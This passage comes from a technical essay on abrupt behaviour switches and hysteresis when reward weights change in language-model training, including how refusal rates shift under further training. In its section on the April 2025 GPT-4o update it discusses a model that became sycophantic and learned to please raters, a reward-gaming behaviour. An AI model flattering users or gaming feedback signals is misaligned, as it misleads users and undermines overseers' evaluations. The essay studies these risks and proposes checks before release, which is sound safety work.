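The formula can also account for fast relearning. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are safe. Its safe answers are spread evenly over ten wordings, and so are its unsafe answers. The developer trains it on one of the safe wordings, a refusal. D is 0.1 and the bracket is 0.1 − 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.16. A second model learned this refusal earlier and then mostly stopped giving safe answers. Its safe share is also 20%, but half of its safe answers use the familiar refusal. D is now 0.5 and the bracket is about 0.52, so this model at first becomes safer more than three times as fast. Before the training,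 both models would get the same score on a test that counts safe answers.

### A trace at matched behaviour

Huang and colleagues tested this prediction in three stages. They trained a model on one behaviour for 128 to 1,024 steps, then on the opposite behaviour until its score returned to the original level, and then on the first behaviour again. For film reviews and safety, the scores at the start of the third stage were within half a percentage point of the original. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour.

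They also measured how likely the models found the text from the first stage when their scores were back at the original level. For one random seed of Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probabilities per token were:

| Steps in the first stage | Positive film reviews | Safe answers | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | −3.000 | −1.376 | −2.318 |
| 128 | −2.893 | −1.152 | −2.080 |
| 256 | −2.885 | −1.103 | −2.111 |
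| 512 | −2.881 | −1.064 | −1.925 |
| 1,024 | −2.874 | −1.041 | −2.131 |

A rise from −3.000 to −2.893 makes each token about 11% more likely and a passage of 50 tokens about 200 times as likely. This difference is large given that the models write positive reviews equally often.

The base model is a poor comparison, though, because it was not trained on the second stage as well as the first. In the second stage, the other models were trained on thousands of negative film reviews, which probably made positive ones more predictable too. A model trained only on the second stage would show how much of the rise this explains.

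The differences between 128 and 1,024 steps are better evidence because all of these models went through both stages. The difference is 0.111 for safe answers and only 0.019 for film reviews, though the film review difference has the same sign in all three seeds. The figures for bad advice are noisier and don't rise steadily.

### A pull or an imprint

If a pull towards pretraining were the whole explanation, a model whose behaviour had returned to the base level would keep nothing from its earlier training and would relearn the behaviour at the same speed however long the first stage had lasted. If training leaves an imprint, longer first stages should lead to faster relearning, as Huang and colleagues found. Their result doesn't disprove the pull, which could return the behaviour to the base level while the imprint remains. They consider the two explanations compatible.

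Neither explanation requires two stable policies at the same weight, as the fold model does. In the spring analogy, two springs have a single resting length for each load, so adding and then removing a load produces no hysteresis loop. An imprint can form in a landscape with one valley if the valley has a flat floor, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The model's history determines where on the floor it ends up, and it crosses no hill on the way back.

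A developer can distinguish a model trapped in a local optimum from one that only retains traces of earlier training by returning to the first objective and continuing to train. The trapped model keeps its current behaviour unless noise in training moves it out of that optimum. The other model recovers the old behaviour, and its history affects only how quickly it does so.

### Matched models that diverge

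An imprint can also affect training on a new objective. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. All six copies received the same instruction training and then scored within about one point of one another on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

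The two copies then diverged under the same DPO training. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had read ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy that had read about harmful requests and how to criticise unsafe answers. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task gave a similar result. Both copies learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the first copy and 6.1 in the second.

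The order of the texts also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. During DPO, the refusal rate fell by about 21 points for the copy trained on the safety text last, compared with 36 for the copy trained on it first. Since only the order differed, this is clear evidence of path dependence, but not of hysteresis. Neither copy went back to an earlier objective, and the DPO training was short, so the two might have converged if it had continued.

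The effect shrank with more pretraining. The 500 million tokens saved 9.1 points of refusals when they followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because the standard deviation between seeds was 4.5 points. A developer of a fully pretrained model would therefore need much more than 500 million tokens to expect a similar effect.

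Not all of the saved refusals were useful, either. The copy with safety text also refused harmless requests more often than the other copy, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

### How long the old ability lasts

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught small language models an artificial grammar in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansion rules. They then deleted half of these rules and continued training on sequences that used only the rest. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output, but they could still correctly continue a sequence in which a deleted rule had appeared earlier. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

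Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time until the models stopped using the deleted rules, but quadrupled the time until they stopped understanding them. Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the parameters move. The training data consistently push against using the deleted rules, so the parameters move a distance proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. Random movements, rather than a consistent push, wear away the models' understanding of these rules. These movements partly cancel out, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

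A strong enough pull towards the pretrained parameters preserved the old ability without bringing the deleted rules back into the output. Strong weight decay destroyed that ability sooner.

Luo and colleagues then switched training back to the full grammar, though with only one random seed. The models started using the deleted rules again no matter when during fine-tuning the switch happened. If they still understood the rules at that point, they relearned the rules at the three higher levels of the grammar much faster than an untrained model learned them. If they no longer did, they relearned only the top level faster than an untrained model, and the other levels more slowly.

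The simplest, bottom-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo their suppression. Recovering a behaviour can therefore take longer than first learning it, which is lag rather than hysteresis.

A small model trained on English and French gave similar results. When training continued on English alone, the model nearly stopped writing French within 100 steps. Its French recovered immediately if bilingual training resumed around then, but far more slowly after much longer training on English.

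## Predicting AI behaviour near a switch

A developer would rather find a switch before crossing it, because the old behaviour may return slowly or not at all. With a list of policies and their scores, the developer could calculate the distance to the next switch with one division. Nobody has such a list for a large model, so its developer has to rely on tests and warning signs, all of which can fail.

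### The distance to the next switch

As w rises, a rival overtakes the best policy after a distance of

gap between their weighted sums ÷ rate at which the gap closes.

For the same three vertices, (0, 10), (6, 4) and (8, 0), the best policy at w = 0.48 is (0, 10), with a weighted sum of 5.20. The next best is (6, 4), with 4.96, so the gap is 0.24. As w increases, the first sum falls by 10 per unit of w and the second rises by 2, so the gap closes at a rate of 12. The switch is 0.24/12 = 0.02 away, at w = 0.50.

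The policy with the second-highest sum isn't always the next to take over. Suppose the list also includes (1, 8.9), which has a sum of 5.11 at w = 0.48. It trails by only 0.09, but the gap closes at a rate of 2.1 per unit of w, so w would have to rise by another 0.044 for it to catch up. (6, 4) takes the lead before then. The developer can find the next policy to take over by dividing each rival's gap by the rate at which it closes and taking the smallest result.

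Small errors in the scores make the location of the switch uncertain. If each weighted sum has a standard error of 0.1, the estimated distance of 0.02 from the current weight to the switch has a standard error of about 0.012, so the switch could be 0.04 away or right at the current weight.

Overlooking a rival policy does more harm. A developer who knows only (0, 10) and (8, 0) calculates a distance to the switch of 1.36/18, or about 0.076, and concludes that w = 0.52 is safe. But the best policy at that weight is (6, 4), which scores 6 points lower on caution than (0, 10). An undiscovered rival can only bring the switch closer, so the calculated distance is an upper limit. Large models usually have undiscovered rivals.

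The developer can compare the current model with models trained at other weights. A model's scores on the two objectives don't depend on w, so the developer can calculate its weighted sum at w = 0.48 without training anything. If a model trained at w = 0.7 has a higher weighted sum there than the current model, the current model is not the best available, and the formula no longer applies to it.

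The formula also gives the weight at which the best policy changes, but a learner may change its policy at a different weight. In the fold model, a learner at w = 0.48 is 0.02 from the tie but keeps its old policy until w = 0.692.

With a KL penalty, the rival behaviour appears before the tie, so its frequency allows a second estimate. If τ = 0.1 and the reference policy uses (0, 10) and (6, 4) equally often, the odds against (6, 4) at w = 0.48 are exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11 to 1. A developer who sees (6, 4) in one response out of 12 can calculate the gap of 0.24 from that frequency. With τ = 0.001, the odds are exp(240) to 1, and no feasible amount of sampling would reveal (6, 4).

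### Checks that can miss a switch

Many developers watch the total score, which can hide a jump in the best policy because it stays continuous there. Testing at two weights also gives little information about behaviour at the weights between them. If a model scores (0, 10) at w = 0.4 and (8, 0) at w = 0.7, its scores could change in one jump, in several, or gradually. If both tests give the same scores, a global optimiser must have those scores at every weight in between, because its helpfulness never falls as w rises, but a trained model might not. Behaviour that neither objective measures could also change unnoticed.

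A pilot run can also mislead, because a curve that looks gradual after a little training can become steep after more. Suppose a model starts with an even mix of X = (10, 0) and Y = (0, 10), and each unit of training multiplies the probability of a response by e to the power of its points. After t units, the model behaves like the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore raises the share of X from 49% to 51% after 0.2 units of training, but from 12% to 88% after 10 units.

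Picking the best of several responses has a similar effect, even without further training. If the untrained model writes eight responses and a program keeps the one with the highest weighted sum, users get X 0.4% of the time at w = 0.49 and 99.6% of the time at w = 0.51. The pilot should therefore use the same amount of training as the final system and select responses in the same way.

### Warning signs before a fold

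A learner near a fold point returns more slowly after a small disturbance, because its valley is becoming flat. In the fold model with c = 1, the pull back towards the valley floor is proportional to 3x² − 1, which reaches zero at the fold. With steps of 0.01 times the slope, a learner in the left valley behaves as follows:

| w | Steps to halve a small disturbance | Variance under weak noise (w = 0.50 is 1) |
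|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 81 | 2.3 |
| 0.68 | 157 | 4.5 |
| 0.69 | 365 | 10.5 |

The variance grows because the learner takes longer to recover from each random disturbance, so the effects of successive disturbances add up. Most of the increase comes close to the switch. At w = 0.65, only 0.042 before the switch, the recovery time has little more than doubled.

Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and an influential 2009 paper by Scheffer and colleagues proposed it as a general warning of sudden change. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews the evidence. Populations of yeast and of cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as experimenters pushed them towards collapse. A lake also showed warning signs after researchers added a predator, with a neighbouring lake as a control.

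None of this helps predict a jump at a tie. In the fold model, a disturbance takes 34 steps to halve at w = 0.49 and 36 at w = 0.51, so the recovery time doesn't reveal the weight at which the right valley becomes the deeper one. A global optimiser finds the best policy afresh at each weight, so it has no recovery that could slow down before it jumps at the tie. The nearest ecological case in the review is a model of vegetation in dry regions, where a change in one patch can spread to all the others while each patch is still far from its own fold point. The whole system then changes without the usual warning.

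Boettiger and colleagues also describe a simulated food chain in which a slight increase in environmental noise wiped out the top predator, though neither the variance nor the skew of any population had changed beforehand. In another model, the variance fell before the collapse. Slowing down can also occur without a later jump. For example, the fold model has no fold when c = −0.1, but a disturbance still takes about 45 steps to halve at w = 0.3 and 690 at w = 0.5.

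Even before a true fold, the signs are hard to read. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, took three records and fitted two models to each, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold. They simulated 500 new records from each model and tested whether rising variance could tell the two groups apart. They also tried comparing directly how well each model fitted a record. When they set each test to catch 90% of the approaching folds, the false alarm rates were:

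| Record | Data points | Rising variance | Comparing fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core before a glaciation | 121 | 93% | 0% |

These conditions favoured both tests, because every simulated collapse came from a fold. If 5 in 100 changes of weight bring a model close to a fold, the variance test at its lowest false-alarm rate, 49%, would raise about 51 alarms per 100 changes, of which 4 or 5 would be genuine.

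Warning signs seem more reliable than they are if we look for them only in models that have already jumped. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions and selected 266 that had died out by chance. Nothing was driving these populations towards a fold, but they showed rising variance and autocorrelation more often than the others did. A population that dies out by chance does so through a run of bad luck, which looks like a trend. Only repeated experiments that include the cases with no collapse avoid this bias.

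For a network in training, the developer can cause the disturbance by training a copy for a few steps on slightly different data. They could then put the copy back on the original objective and count the steps until its earlier behaviour returns. As in a sweep, the learning rate has to stay the same at every objective weight.

### What disagreement between seeds can show

If training runs at the same weight split into two groups, two outcomes are possible at that weight. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such splits when the weight was a share of the training data. They reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to random values, then trained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

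With 5% exam questions, nearly all the models scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format. With 10%, the models formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy.

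A developer who ran one seed per mixture would have seen a jump at a random point between 5% and 20%. In another experiment, small networks learned to add long numbers. As network size increased, the most common accuracy jumped, while the average over seeds rose more gradually because the probability of success was changing bit by bit.

If seeds disagree over a range of weights, a single run in that range therefore doesn't reliably predict behaviour. Pollanen likewise treats a peak in the variance between seeds as the edge of a sensitive region that a coarse sweep could miss. The disagreement doesn't show hysteresis, because none of these runs had trained at another weight first.

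Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues gave each run different random layers, so the runs started far apart. Ordinary fine-tuning runs start from the same checkpoint and may agree because they are all stuck in the same low-loss region. A few runs can also agree by chance. If each run has a one in ten chance of ending up in the other group, five runs will all agree 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing both outcomes.

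### Why users may never see a jump

Jumps in the optimal policy will probably rarely be visible in practice. Nearly all language model training includes something that smooths the policy's response to the weights, such as a KL penalty, early stopping or noise that lets the learner move between local optima. A jump may also not matter much, because someone who moves w from 0.45 to 0.55 in one step gets the same result whether the policy jumps between those values or changes steeply but continuously. People also use a language model in many different situations, and its behaviour needn't switch at the same weight in all of them.

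The last point is the strongest. Suppose the switching weights of different situations are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, and in each situation helpfulness goes from 0 to 10 at the switch. At weight w, a share (w − 0.4)/0.2 of the situations have switched:

| w | Situations switched | Average helpfulness | Helpfulness where the switch is at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 25% | 2.5 | 0 |
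| 0.49 | 45% | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 55% | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 75% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The average across situations changes linearly, even though the behaviour in each situation switches abruptly. A developer who sees only the average has no reason to suspect a jump.

Something similar may happen over the course of training. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025), a model of reinforcement learning called CoNet goes through a long stage of slow overall progress. But accuracy on each individual problem rises sharply at its own time, with a peak in variance. If this is the variance of right and wrong answers, the peak adds little evidence of a jump, because that variance is always highest at 50% accuracy, however gradual the rise.

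Sun and Wang also found that performance changed continuously with model size, on all twelve benchmarks they used. They compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones (described in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*). But these results are averages over many questions and many kinds of model, so they would look smooth whether or not there were jumps in individual cases.

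All this makes a visible jump in the average unlikely, but a user whose situation switches still experiences the full change. In the example, raising w by 0.01 changes the average by half a point, and 5% of situations go from one extreme to the other. If 1% of requests concern medical emergencies and all of them switch at w = 0.52, the switch adds only a tenth of a point to the average.

Repeated sampling can distinguish flips from gradual change even when the average is 5 in both cases. The developer runs each prompt 50 times at w = 0.5. If the model's behaviour flips in each situation, about half the prompts get cautious answers every time and the other half get helpful answers every time. If its behaviour changes gradually and in step across situations, every prompt gets a mixture of the two.

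The average is steeper when the switching weights are closer together. If they all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, a step of 0.01 flips half of the situations instead of 5%. Switching weights may cluster in language models, because all situations share the same parameters and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects. The assumption of an even spread therefore needs to be tested.

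### Jumps that come from the metric

The way a model is measured can also make a smooth change look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection to reports that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability roughly p^L.

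The same arithmetic applies to a change in weight. Suppose an AI agent's task has 30 steps, and raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 increases its success rate on each step linearly from 90% to 99%. Its success rate on the whole task is then 4% at w = 0.4, 18% at 0.5 and 74% at 0.6. Someone who counts only finished tasks will see most of the improvement in the second half of the range.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two measures, one that requires an exact match with the right answer and one that checks whether the model ranks the right option first. When they scored Google's LaMDA models by the probabilities the models gave each option, the jumps disappeared. On a larger set of arithmetic problems, small GPT-3 models that had seemed unable to do the task got a few right. The researchers also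 made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable measure.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later tracked models' results on two multiple-choice exams during training. Both accuracy and the probability of the right answer stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. This narrows the objection, although softmax can make even a probability rise steeply.

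Berti and colleagues object to one of the smooth measures, which counts wrong tokens. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7000. They also point out that Gu and colleagues saw their thresholds for memorising biographies in the validation loss, a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still an open question which of the others reflect a real change inside the model.

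So a developer who sees a jump should first check whether it still appears under a continuous score. *From Approximation to Emergence* also suggests separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Separating the items matters because pooling them can create an apparent threshold or hide a real one.

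A sudden change can do harm even if it is an artefact of the metric. If the agent has to complete all 30 steps to move money or delete files, its users care about the success rate for the whole task, and that rate does climb steeply. The all-or-nothing score is therefore better for judging how much the change matters, even though the continuous score is better for predicting it.

### The April 2025 sycophancy update

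OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case in which a change in rewards may have caused a jump in a deployed model's behaviour. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the model's flattery of users, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

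OpenAI's longer account describes several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that the combination may have changed the model's behaviour.

A switch would explain that. Suppose w starts at 0.48 and each of three changes has the same effect as raising it by 0.01. In the example with three vertices, any one change leaves the best policy at (0, 10), but all three together move it to (6, 4). A gradual change would explain it equally well. If each improvement made the model a little more sycophantic, testers could have missed the three small effects individually but noticed their sum.

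The tests before release also fit both explanations. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well in the trial.

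OpenAI went back to the old model instead of training the sycophantic one further with the old rewards, so the return to normal is not evidence for or against hysteresis.

Xu's paper on jumps in optimal policies mentions the GPT-4o update as an example of a sudden shift in style. But nobody can tell whether sycophancy rose abruptly without the reward weights or results for versions in between. Xu is more careful about a similar case, in which Liang and colleagues removed whole datasets from a training mixture and performance shifted widely. Xu calls that evidence only suggestive, because the removal may have changed the effective reward a lot. The GPT-4o update may also have changed the effective reward a lot, so it too is only suggestive evidence.

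To find out, OpenAI could train models with the feedback reward at perhaps ten different weights, leave out the other changes, and measure sycophancy on each prompt with several seeds.

### Before approving a change of weight

Someone who has to approve a new weight can't count on a warning sign or on a smooth average. The following rules cover most of the failures above:

1. Ask for the distance to the nearest known switch, with its margin of error, and for the list of rivals behind it. If the list contains only two or three models, treat the distance as a guess.
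2. Have the developer calculate the weighted sums of models trained at quite different weights, at both the current and the proposed weight. If one of them beats the candidate, find out why before going further.
3. Test at the proposed weight and a little beyond it, with full-length training and several seeds. If behaviour is very different just past the proposed weight, choose another weight or impose a constraint instead.
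4. Look at how many prompts changed from one behaviour to the other, and check rare, high-stakes prompts separately. If none of 300 such prompts changes, the true share is probably below 1%. With 30 prompts, it could still be almost 10%.
5. Test all planned changes together, even if each has passed on its own. Include behaviours that no reward measures. Since the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has said that it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.
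6. Decide in advance which result would stop the release. A false alarm usually means a few more training runs, while a missed switch reaches every user, so it makes sense to accept a fair number of false alarms.
7. Keep the old model and plan to restore it if something goes wrong, because setting the weight back may not be enough.
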